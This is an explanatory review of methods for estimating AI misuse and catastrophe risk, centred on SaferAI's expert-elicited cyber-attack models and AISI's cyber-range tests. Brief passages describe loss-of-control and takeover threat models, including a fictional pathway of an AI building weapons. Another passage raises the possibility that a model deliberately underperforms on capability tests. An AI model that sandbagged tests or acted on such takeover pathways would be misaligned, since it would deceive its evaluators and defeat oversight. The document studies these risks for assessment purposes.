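Propagation operators matter more for slow, social harms. If many hospitals buy the same diagnostic model, a small bias against one group of patients occurs at all of them at once, and it becomes harder to correct as doctors adapt their practice to the model.

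Assessors trace pathways forward from risk sources and backward from harms. Working forward, they might go from advanced reasoning to the exploitation of a software flaw, then to a disrupted power grid. Working backward, they might start from the manipulation of a whole society and find that it requires detailed psychological modelling, which requires strong reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour. Each direction is a check on the other. For example, if assessors identify a serious harm that they did not reach by working forward, this suggests that the forward search missed something.

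To estimate likelihood, Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified formula for a misuse scenario:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The vertical bar means "given that". With invented probabilities of 90%, 20% and 5%, the result is 0.9%. The formula is easy to misapply because it treats misuse as a single event. If the people who misuse the model make 20 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%, and the result rises to about 11.5%. The paper tells assessors to account for repeated opportunities and for dependence between steps, but neither appears in the formula.

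Assessors place each scenario in one of nine likelihood bands, most of which span a factor of ten, and one of six severity bands. The severity bands start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with equivalents for money, jobs and the environment. In the first three bands and the fifth, each death corresponds to $10 million of damage. The fourth band's $40 billion doesn't fit this pattern and is probably a misprint for $400 billion.

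A grid then converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. A 0.9% chance of at least 700 deaths gets a 5, while an 11.5% chance gets a 7. When an aspect has several scenarios, the final report shows the highest level, so a developer cannot hide one high result by averaging. Readers need the accompanying count of scenarios to distinguish a system with one scenario at level 7 from a system with fifty.

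The method comes as a spreadsheet workbook, which was in early user testing when the paper appeared. Expert reviewers liked its structure, but the paper leaves it to later studies to test whether assessors who use the workbook find more hazards and whether separate teams reach similar bands. Murray and colleagues call the approach systematic but worry that it could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

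### Sorting risks by their shape

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, starts with six commonly discussed risks and describes each along seven dimensions. The risks include cyber offence, sudden loss of control (a superintelligent AI takes over) and gradual loss of control (people come to depend on AI systems).

| Dimension | Cyber offence | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
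|---|---|---|---|
| Intent: does anyone mean the harm? | Intentional | Variable | Unintentional |
| Competency: does the AI succeed or fail? | Succeeds | Succeeds | Variable |
| Entity: do humans or AIs act? | Variable | AI | Variable |
| Polarity: one agent, or several interacting? | One | One | Several |
| Linearity: a simple chain, or feedback loops? | Chain | Chain | Feedback loops |
| Reach: does harm spill over to outsiders? | No | No | No |
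| Order: direct effect, or a later consequence? | Direct | Direct | Variable |

Chin uses the dimensions to identify measures that could work for a whole class of risks. Where harm is intentional, for example, he suggests customer checks and stronger security for the model. Where harm arises through feedback loops, he suggests STPA, because conventional methods are better suited to simple chains.

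Some of Chin's labels are doubtful. He classes biological attacks as having no spillover to people outside the chain of activity, although a pandemic could harm such people. For gradual loss of control, he labels both competency and order "variable" in his discussion but "competent" and "first-order" in his summary table. He acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective, and they are probably more useful for prompting discussion than for classifying risks consistently across analysts.

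The second half of the method is a pathway from a hazard through an event to a consequence. For cyber offence, the hazard is a model with offensive skills, the event is an attack, and the consequence is damage such as the compromise of critical infrastructure. Chin treats the capability as the hazard because it is useful for defence as well as attack. He then marks where measures could limit the model's offensive skills (upstream), strengthen defences (downstream) and contain the damage (further downstream).

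The balance between upstream and downstream measures varies by risk. For a sudden loss of control, Chin puts the measures mainly upstream, such as halting development when models come close to dangerous levels of automated research. For a gradual loss of control, the hazard is a generally capable AI that most people want, so most measures have to be downstream. One example is making sure that people who lose their jobs to AI can still meet their basic needs, which a developer of general-purpose models can do little about alone.

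Chin draws one pathway for each risk and assigns no probabilities. The pathway for sudden loss of control follows a fictional story in which an AI makes biological weapons and builds drones. A single pathway without probabilities can show where a measure might be applied, but not which of two measures is the better use of money.

### How finely to divide a chain, and which chains to draw

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, build chains that will later be quantified. They keep dividing a step until an expert can estimate each part, or until they already have data on how often the whole step succeeds. For example, if an analyst knows how often a certain kind of group breaks into companies' systems, splitting initial access into five smaller steps may only add error. They also leave out anything the attacker could do without and avoid counting the same failure twice.

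A detailed chain shows where a barrier would help most and makes it easier to match a step to a test of the model. But it leaves out routes that an expert judging the whole step would have included automatically. Experts may also imagine different attacks as they estimate the smaller parts, so the combined result may not describe any attack that could happen.

The analyst also has to decide which chains to draw. Murray and colleagues describe each cyber scenario by its actor, target and vector (the type of attack). They take actors from a five-level scale that runs from amateur hackers to the most capable states, targets from government lists of critical sectors, and vectors from research on real incidents. Combining these gives 560 possible scenarios. SaferAI narrowed them to nine for its cyber study because the experts' estimates for one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work.

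The researchers first rule out combinations of attacker and target that are historically rare or implausible, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence targets. They then look for scenarios that show the different ways AI could help, whether by improving an attacker's skills, increasing the number of attacks, or making a new type of attack possible. The extortion case is an obvious candidate because it is already common and AI could affect both the quality and the number of attempts.

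The losses from nine modelled scenarios cannot be converted directly into a total for all 560. Adding them up would leave out the other 551, and multiplying the sum by 560/9 would assume that the nine were typical, but the researchers chose them for their importance. Murray and colleagues say that anyone who uses such a set to define an overall risk limit must first work out how each modelled scenario relates to the wider category it represents. This will often require judgement.

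Murray and colleagues also admit a bias toward attacks that have been common in the past. Experts suggested stranger combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with a self-spreading program. Murray and colleagues argue that such cases probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. This argument is reasonable for a one-year forecast, but it quickly gets weaker as the period lengthens or models improve.

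### Failure modes that nobody lists

In all these methods, the list of scenarios may be incomplete, a weakness Kaplan and Garrick conceded. The problem is worse for AI because, as Wisakanto and colleagues point out, a system may itself discover ways to fail that no designer anticipated. A missing scenario adds nothing to the total, so omissions lower the estimate.

Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every hazard, but argue that assessors can sample the possibilities in an organised way. They say this helps with risks that people understand but have not connected to the system being assessed, and with risks that people expect but cannot yet describe well. For risks that nobody expects or understands, they recommend an ample buffer in the estimate. Assessors pick hazards that come to mind, often prompted by the examples in front of them. They therefore cannot calculate a margin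 of error, as a pollster who picks people at random can, or use the number of hazards they find to estimate reliably how many they missed.

Working backward from harms sometimes deals better with routes to harm that nobody has listed. There are far more ways to break into a company than things an extortionist can do once inside, so a barrier close to the harm, such as offline backups, works even if the extortionist got in by an unlisted route. This approach is weakest for a sudden loss of control, where most of the measures come early and there may be no reliable barrier close to the harm.

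Analysts can also account for missing routes by adding a "leak" term, the chance that the attacker completes a step by some route not in the tree. It is the single-step counterpart of Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. Suppose two independent routes to the same step have a 10% and a 20% chance of success. An OR gate gives a total of 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%. Adding a 5% leak raises the total to 1 − (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8), or 31.6%. The 5% is a guess, but stating it lets readers challenge it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the leak term is important but set it to zero for simplicity, so their trees do not account for unlisted routes.

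How much an incomplete list of scenarios matters depends on what the developer wants to conclude. One credible scenario with a high enough risk is a good reason to hold a model back, even if the list omits many others. Showing that the total risk is low is much harder, because each omitted scenario makes the total look lower than it is.

Touzet and colleagues argue that developers should not replace the list of risk scenarios with a safety case, which argues directly that the system is safe. Developers writing a safety case look for the smallest set of evidence that credibly supports their claim, and sometimes replace a claim they cannot test with a related one they can. The argument may be convincing while plausible failures remain unexamined. Touzet and colleagues would use risk scenarios within a safety case, as evidence for the claim that the developer has identified all the key hazards.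 They also want developers to revise the scenarios as tests and incidents reveal new routes to harm. Revision should work tolerably well for extortion, where attacks are frequent and each one does limited damage, but it offers much less protection against a harm so large that its first occurrence would be a catastrophe.

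## Putting numbers on the chain with expert judgement

Once analysts have drawn a chain of events, they still have to estimate how often it starts, how likely each step is and how much damage follows. For most AI scenarios there is no record that would give these values, so somebody has to judge them. SaferAI published a method for doing this in December 2025, and Jackson and colleagues count it as one of two leading proposals. Murray and colleagues divide the method into six steps:

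1. Choose the scenarios to model.
2. Break each scenario into parameters: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these parameters for the baseline, in which attackers get little or no help from AI.
4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities, such as benchmark scores, from which experts can infer how much an AI model would help.
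5. Ask experts what value each parameter would take at different levels of the indicator.
6. Combine the answers into an estimate of total yearly harm, with its uncertainty.

The method separates the number of attackers from the number of attempts because AI might both draw new people into crime and let existing criminals work faster.

### The extortion case in figures

The extortion case from earlier shows how the parameters combine. All the figures in this table are invented.

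| | Baseline | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 | 1.20 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 6 | 1.50 |
| Chance of initial access | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.33 |
| Chance of movement inside the network | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Chance of completed extortion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Chance that all three steps succeed | 0.06 | 0.10 | 1.67 |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.5 million | 1.25 |
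| Expected yearly loss | $24 million | $90 million | 3.75 |

In the baseline, the groups make 200 attempts a year and 6% of them succeed. That gives 12 successful attacks and an expected loss of $24 million. With AI, they make 360 attempts and 10% succeed, which gives 36 successful attacks and a loss of $90 million. The marginal risk is $66 million a year.

The increases multiply, so the loss nearly quadruples even though none of the estimated parameters rises by more than half. This also makes it hard to say how much of the $66 million increase comes from any one change. Raising only the number of attempts would add $12 million to the loss, taking it from $24 million to $36 million. Raising it after all the other changes would add $30 million, taking the loss from $60 million to $90 million.

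SaferAI's researchers avoid this problem by comparing the logarithms of the ratios, which add up to the same total in any order. In this example, about 39% of the increase comes from the higher chance of success, 31% from more attempts per group, 17% from greater damage and 14% from the extra groups.

### When one step depends on another

Multiplying 0.3 by 0.4 by 0.5 is correct only if each number is the chance of a step among the attempts that have got that far. Suppose instead that an analyst estimated each step for the average company, and that half of all companies have weak defences and half have strong ones:

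| | Initial access | Movement | Completed extortion | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak defences | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Strong defences | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.006 |
| Average of the two | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.108 |

The averages for the separate steps are the same as in the baseline, but the true chance of success is 10.8%, not 6%, so the expected loss is $43.2 million rather than $24 million. The chance is higher because five out of six companies that attackers enter are weakly defended, and those companies are also easier to move through and to extort. Among attempts that gain access, the chance of movement through the network is about 0.53, and among those that also achieve movement, the chance of completing the extortion is 0.675. Multiplying the 0.3 chance of gaining access by these two figures gives 10.8%.

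Dependence can also make simple multiplication overestimate the risk, as when a break-in alerts the company's security staff and makes later steps harder.

Murray and colleagues deal with this by asking experts for the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded, which in principle makes it valid to multiply the probabilities. These probabilities are hard to estimate because at every step the expert has to picture only the companies that attackers have already got into, and can easily slip back to thinking about a typical company. Attackers may also repeat a step several times in one attack, for example by moving from machine to machine, and the expert has to combine all the repetitions into one probability.

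The method leaves out some other dependencies. For example, a higher chance of success would probably attract more criminals. If a 10% success rate drew in 90 groups rather than 60, the loss with AI would be $135 million instead of $90 million.

### What the experts are asked

Analysts can estimate much of the baseline from crime statistics, case studies and incident reports. They have far less evidence about the effect of AI, especially of models that do not exist yet, so SaferAI's method relies on a hypothetical question: if a particular benchmark task is the hardest that an AI model can solve, and a criminal group has full access to that model, what is the chance that the group succeeds at a given step?

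A task counts as the "hardest" an AI model can solve if the model solves it more than nine times out of ten, solves easier tasks too, and usually fails at anything harder. Experts should also infer what else such a model could do. For example, a model that can exploit a difficult flaw in a web server can probably write a decent script for searching a stolen database, even if no benchmark task covers that.

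Asking the question in this indirect way lets analysts reuse the answers. When a developer releases a new AI model, analysts can find the hardest task it solves and look up the experts' estimates for that level, without bringing the experts together again. They can also estimate the risk from a level of capability that no model has reached. A trial in which people attempt an attack with and without AI would give more direct evidence, but it can only test existing systems.

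One problem is that real AI models do not solve tasks in order of difficulty. The cyber risk models that apply this method, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), use two benchmarks. Cybench consists of hacking exercises, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench consists of real software flaws, which a language model ranked by difficulty, and an expert checked part of the ranking.

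On BountyBench, the best AI agent the researchers knew of had found five of the 47 flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from the easiest. The researchers added up these ranks to get 113, then looked for the longest run of flaws, starting from the easiest, whose ranks added up to no more than that. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the agent as able to find the 14 easiest flaws, although it had found only two of those and three much harder ones. The researchers call the procedure imperfect, and it means that the experts' answers describe a kind of AI model that nobody has built.

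### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI collects the answers using the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). It is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see what the others think and then estimate again.

In the first stage, each expert studies the risk model alone and gives estimates with written reasons. The experts then meet online to discuss the results, concentrating on the parameters where they disagree most. In SaferAI's study, superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, ran the discussion and questioned the experts' reasoning. Each expert then makes final estimates in private, and can keep their original ones even if the group disagrees. The analysts combine the final estimates.

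For each parameter and level of capability, an expert gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the two limits. For the chance of initial access, for instance, an expert might answer 25%, 60%, 40% and 80%. The 80% means the expert sees a one in five chance that the true value is below 25% or above 60%. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence, which is common when people have to give a range for a preset level, such as 90%.

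This takes a lot of work. SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on small companies has ten parameters to estimate at five levels of capability, so each expert must provide 50 sets of estimates in each round. To save time, the researchers do not ask about steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time, since AI can add little there.

### From separate answers to a range of losses

The researchers connect the answers with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and arrows show which quantities depend on which others. Each node has probabilities for its possible values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. In SaferAI's networks, arrows run from the benchmark results to quantities such as the number of attackers and the chance of each step, and from these to the total loss. An analyst can enter a benchmark result and see how the estimated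 loss changes.

A Bayesian network can also represent some of the dependence described above. In the extortion case, an analyst could add a node for the strength of a company's defences, with arrows to all three steps. In the cyber study, the benchmark results partly play this role, because a more capable AI model can make several steps easier at once. The study's simplified networks give the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but an analyst cannot use them to work out, for example, how much more likely one step becomes if another has succeeded.

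The researchers then have to turn each expert's four numbers into a probability distribution. For the chance of a step, they use a beta distribution, which always stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage, they use a PERT distribution, which has a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*. Its mean is:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the damage from an attack is most likely to be $2 million but could be anywhere from $0.5 million to $9.5 million. The mean is then $3 million, well above the most likely value, because the range extends much further upwards than downwards. (The example treats the expert's limits as absolute. SaferAI fits *a* and *b* so that the distribution matches the expert's stated confidence.)

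The last stage is a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's distributions, and calculates the yearly loss. It repeats this many times, and the results form a distribution of possible losses.

Using one expert's estimates at a time matters because an expert who is worried about one parameter may well be worried about others. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one expert expects 40 groups with a 5% success rate, while another expects 80 groups with a 15% success rate. Both expect six attempts per group and $2.5 million in damage per success. The first expert's estimates give a yearly loss of $30 million and the second's give $180 million, an average of $105 million. Averaging the parameters before multiplying gives 60 groups and a 10% success rate, which produces the earlier figure of $90 million and hides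 the sixfold difference between the experts.

Murray and colleagues want to support claims of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damages", but the distribution from their simulation covers only the experts' uncertainty about *average* yearly damage. It leaves out random variation from year to year. If everyone agreed that an attack had a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, the expected loss would be $100 million a year. The simulation would return that figure every time, because nobody disputes it, and the possible $10 billion loss would not appear in the results. Kaplan and Garrick preferred a curve to a single product because of the same problem. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risks with rare, extreme outcomes, and they recommend modelling those separately.

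### Nine models of cyber attack

The nine scenarios in the cyber study range from amateurs who redirect company invoices to spies from a leading state who steal weapons designs. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies by an organised criminal group, which is close to the extortion case. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers estimated the effects of AI with simulated experts, by prompting a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different specialists. One human expert checked the simulated estimates for implausible values.

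The study compares the baseline with two levels of AI. "State of the art" means the best results the researchers had in late 2025, and "saturated" means a model that reliably solves every task in the two benchmarks. At both levels, the study assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the model and that defenders do not improve their defences in response. The results are therefore closer to an estimate of risk without mitigations than to a forecast.

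In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the state-of-the-art level increased the expected loss. The largest proportional increase was in phishing by amateurs, where, according to the simulated experts, existing AI could already help to research victims and write personal messages. Expected losses rose further at the saturated level. For attacks on large electricity companies, for example, current AI could not help much with sophisticated exploits, according to the simulated experts, but a model able to solve all the benchmark tasks probably could.

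AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. No single factor (number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success or damage) explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts' explanations were that criminals who attack more often are more likely to attract police attention, and that they may lack the infrastructure for more attacks. A developer who assumes that AI mainly increases the number of attacks could therefore miss much of the effect.

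The researchers also tested whether AI would let criminals move on to larger victims. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware, where the number of groups attacking small companies rose but the number attacking large ones hardly changed. The results for power grids were mixed. More attackers went after large electricity companies, but successful attacks on them increased less than those on small ones.

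### Two scenarios in which AI seemed to reduce risk

The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the expected loss fell at the state-of-the-art level. One explanation is that unreliable AI misleads skilled attackers or slows them down. The simulated experts suggested this could happen, although they also thought top state hackers would be good at avoiding such problems.

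The other explanation is a flaw in the estimates. The simulated experts often gave much narrower and more symmetric ranges than those in the baseline. Under the PERT formula, this can lower the mean even when an expert expects more damage. The earlier baseline for damage had a most likely value of $2 million, a range of $0.5 million to $9.5 million and a mean of $3 million. Suppose a simulated expert thinks AI makes attacks slightly worse and raises the most likely value to $2.2 million, but gives a range of only $1.5 million to $3.5 million. The mean falls to $2.3 million, almost a quarter below the baseline.

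Murray and colleagues believe both explanations apply but do not report how much each contributed. The same flaw could have understated the increases in other scenarios. These results therefore do not justify concluding that AI makes espionage less dangerous, or relying much on the exact ranking of the nine scenarios.

### Human and simulated experts

The ransomware scenario for small companies is the only one with estimates from both human and simulated experts. The two groups largely agreed on the chance of success at each step. The simulated estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, and never more than 15% away. The groups disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, where the simulated estimates were sometimes as much as 70% lower.

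These differences compound. If the simulated experts put the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage at half the human figures, their total would be one-eighth as large even if both groups agreed on every probability. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one. The researchers point out that if the other eight scenarios have the same bias, their results are too low.

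The comparison does not establish which group was right. The average of the human results lay above the middle half of the distribution because a relatively small share of very high values raised it a lot. The human experts also became less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which makes sense because nobody has seen criminals use such systems. The simulated experts showed no such pattern. Their estimates were also closer together, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because all five were the same language model with different instructions.

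The human estimates also had problems. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range. The researchers measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. One expert's estimate for a world with AI was three times lower than the baseline, apparently made without taking the baseline into account. Another expert gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. With only nine experts, a few answers like these can noticeably change the result.

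For these reasons, Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions, but they think the results are still useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first. Such comparisons seem reasonable within the ransomware model that human experts worked on, but less so between scenarios that rely only on simulated experts.

### Checking the estimates

SaferAI ran a small experiment to see whether its expert reviewers would notice mistakes in the baseline. One reviewer received a ransomware scenario with twelve probabilities. The researchers had deliberately changed three of them and rewritten the reasons to fit.

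| Step | Original best guess | False best guess | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code on the victim's machines | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting valuable files | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle |

The reviewer objected to all three, and each time his view was closer to the original figure. Murray and colleagues conclude that the review process works as planned, at least for cyber attacks. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one reviewer, because someone who notices only half of such errors would still catch all three one time in eight.

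The reviewer also knew that some of the values might be false, so he was probably more suspicious than usual. The paper doesn't report what he said about the nine genuine estimates. If he called several of those too high as well, his objections to the false ones are much weaker evidence. All three changes were also large, at 20 percentage points or more. The experiment is some evidence that an alert specialist will notice a big mistake in a baseline figure, but it didn't test whether experts can judge the effect of AI, the harder part of the method.

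Among other tests, SaferAI checked whether its simulated experts gave similar answers when it described the same AI model by its results on Cybench and then by its results on BountyBench. The estimates were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. This shows that the simulated experts are consistent, but their estimates could still be wrong.

The best test would be to compare predictions with what happens. SaferAI's researchers hope to publish predictions before other groups run trials of how much AI helps people with cyber tasks. They also suggest checking predictions against data from companies that track cyber attacks. One of their models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out many more attacks that both lock and steal data. They expect the rise to be large enough for these companies to detect.

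Even then, the results might be hard to interpret, because AI models keep improving while criminals change their tactics, police close down gangs and companies update their defences. If attacks doubled over a year, analysts would struggle to say how much of the increase came from a particular level of AI capability. Finding no increase might be more informative, because if the risk model had predicted ten times as much damage and consistent yearly records showed no change, some part of the risk model would almost certainly be wrong.

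### Other ways to use expert estimates

Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, focus on the resources an attack requires rather than how likely it is to succeed. According to Murray and colleagues, this work draws on more than 12,000 real incidents in which people tried to use AI in cyber attacks. Experts estimated the resources needed for each stage of a typical attack. The researchers treat any stage that takes at least 10% of the total as a bottleneck, then measure how much AI reduces the resources needed for the bottlenecks.

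In the extortion case, suppose that initial access costs a group $50,000, movement through the network $45,000 and the extortion itself $5,000. If AI cut the cost of initial access by 60%, the whole attack would cost $70,000 instead of $100,000. The extortion would not be a bottleneck, because making it free would cut the total by only 5%.

Treating uplift as a fall in the attacker's cost is simpler, as Murray and colleagues concede, and it probably matches how criminals choose their targets. The researchers prefer probabilities because a cost combines time, money and knowledge, which are hard to convert into a common unit, and because they expect probabilities to work for more kinds of risk. Estimating harm from a fall in cost also requires working out how many more attacks would follow and how much damage they would do.

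Luca Righetti, both alone and in a paper with John Halstead, starts with a hypothetical test result. According to Murray and colleagues' summary, one question is how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza. Halstead and Righetti's paper is about AI-enabled computer worms, which are programs that spread by themselves.

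Such an estimate is useful because a developer can prepare it before running a trial and so know in advance how much a given result should matter. But a single estimate covers a long chain of events. The terrorist still has to want to cause an epidemic, obtain materials, avoid detection and release the pathogen successfully, and two experts who give the same answer may disagree widely about each of these.

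The biological case also shows a limit of SaferAI's method. An analyst modelling ransomware can start with hundreds of past attacks and estimate how AI would change their number. For a type of attack that has never happened, the baseline number of attackers and attempts is zero, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. The experts would have to estimate the number of attacks with AI without past attacks to work from. The lack of recent biological attacks does help limit how high the baseline can plausibly be.

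Jackson and colleagues describe the other leading proposal, a Bayesian network that estimates the probability that an AI-enabled threat crosses a level that would require action, such as pausing a release. It models the wider system instead of individual attacks. It also includes defences as separate nodes, which is an advantage over SaferAI's cyber models, which largely leave out how defenders would respond.

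However, large networks need a great many estimates. If a node depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, its full probability table has 1,024 rows. Standard Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, so they cannot directly show attackers and defenders repeatedly adapting to each other.

### Whether the numbers are worth having

Touzet and colleagues' warning about figures that look precise applies to all these methods. SaferAI makes the problem worse by telling its simulated experts to be as accurate as possible and not to stick to round numbers, and by discouraging words such as "roughly". An answer of 43% may contain no more information than "a bit under half", even though it looks better founded.

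Splitting a chain into more steps does not necessarily make the final estimate more accurate. Suppose experts tend to overestimate every step by 10%. The final probability will be about 33% too high with three steps, but about 2.6 times too high with ten. Shared errors like this compound, while random errors partly cancel out. The most serious shared error may be in the tests of the AI model. If testers fail to draw out everything the model can do, or if the model deliberately performs badly, every estimate based on its benchmark results will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would matter more than any other parameter if they added it to their networks.

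A more detailed model also takes more of the experts' time, and few people understand both AI and the risk in question. For these reasons, SaferAI's researchers used simulated experts instead of human ones in eight scenarios, which made the results harder to trust. It might be better to start with a few broad steps and divide a step only when the uncertainty about it could change a decision. In the extortion case, splitting "completed extortion" into five parts would add little if the experts agreed that AI hardly affects it.

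The best argument for using numbers is that people can usefully disagree with them. When the human experts discussed how many criminals would take up ransomware, some thought AI would make little difference because the main obstacle is getting accepted by a gang, not technical skill. Many attackers work as affiliates, who carry out attacks with a larger gang's software. One gang, LockBit, asked new affiliates for a one-bitcoin deposit. Other experts thought newcomers could avoid the gangs by adapting old, freely available ransomware code. Some replied that victims are less likely to pay a group with no reputation.

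Researchers could investigate that disagreement by looking at how many recent attacks came from groups without a known name, and how often the victims paid. If all the experts had rated the risk "high", they might never have discovered that they disagreed.

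## What capability tests and trials with people contribute

The experts in SaferAI's cyber study relied mainly on an AI model's test performance to judge how much it would help criminals. A test can be a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks that the model does alone), an attack range (a simulated network for it to break into) or a randomised trial (some people do a job with AI and others without). These types of test inform different parameters of a risk model, and analysts need different assumptions to turn each type of result into a real-world probability.

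| Design | Parameter it informs | What the analyst has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Chance of success at a single step | The tasks resemble attackers' work, and attackers can get the same performance from the model |
| Attack range | Chance of completing several steps in a row | Real networks are about as easy to attack as the simulated one |
| Randomised trial | Uplift in the chance of success, and in speed | The participants resemble attackers, and attackers still use similar AI models |

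None of the three shows how many criminals will try an attack or how much their victims will lose.

### Benchmarks and a critique of them

Before April 2025, no model could solve the expert-level hacking exercises used by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model from Anthropic, succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

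Using 73% as the chance of initial access in the extortion model would be a mistake. Each exercise contains a weakness planted for the AI model to find, whereas a real company may have none that it can exploit, so the chance of getting into a given company could be far below 73%. But a criminal group that doesn't care which company it extorts can try hundreds, and its chance of getting into at least one could be close to 100%.

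In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), Lukošiūtė and Swanda criticised the practice of judging cyber risk by capability. Murray and colleagues cite their point that capability tests miss how attackers behave, which targets they choose and the exact path to harm. For example, a gang that already gets in with stolen passwords has little reason to adopt a model that is very good at reverse-engineering software.

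SaferAI accepts the criticism and treats a benchmark score as only one input to a causal chain that also includes attackers and damage. Swanda co-wrote SaferAI's cyber report, so their views are similar. Murray and colleagues keep benchmarks because these are reproducible.

This is only a partial answer because the experts still have to account for everything the benchmark leaves out, and they have little evidence about how criminals adopt new tools. Another response is to make the tests more like real attacks.

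### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The model has to complete 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

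With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least as large as 3 versus 6 successes would appear by chance more than a third of the time. A second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems, gives better evidence of real improvement. The earlier checkpoint could not complete it, and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer who had cited the earlier checkpoint's failure as evidence of low risk would have had to withdraw that argument within weeks.

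The later models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 go further and nearly complete the 32 steps, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026).

In the extortion model, this evidence applies to movement inside the network but not to initial access, because the AI model starts with a foothold. The range also has no active defenders or defensive software, and the AI model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but that nobody yet knows whether it could attack well-defended ones.

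The range's lack of defenders can matter more than the test result. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model succeeds in 60% of attempts on networks like the range and in 10% of attempts on networks with good monitoring. If a quarter of the companies that attackers breach resemble the range, the overall chance of movement is (0.25 × 0.6) + (0.75 × 0.1), or 22.5%. If three quarters resemble it, the chance is 47.5%. Tests on a range could supply the 60%, but the 10% is a guess until somebody tests models against defenders, which AISI plans to do.

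Retrying is also easier on a cyber range than in a real company's network. A model that succeeds three times in ten has an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. It can make all five on a range, where nobody notices the failures, but a company with working alarms may stop the attack after the first one.

### Testing a capability together with its affordances

AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the range. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so a token limit is roughly a limit on computing power. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that no model completed the range with a limit below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded no completions and might have concluded that AI could not take over a network.

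Testers call it under-elicitation when a model could do a task but the test did not draw the ability out. This distorts comparisons as well as single scores. AISI estimates that, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best current models have an 80% success rate on tasks that take a human expert roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, it estimates that they reach the same rate on tasks that take roughly 14 hours. Newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones do, so a fixed low limit hides more of the newer models' ability and makes progress look slower.

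The effect varies by benchmark. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with much larger token budgets than usual. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The extra budget added almost nothing on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. On AISI's hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds.

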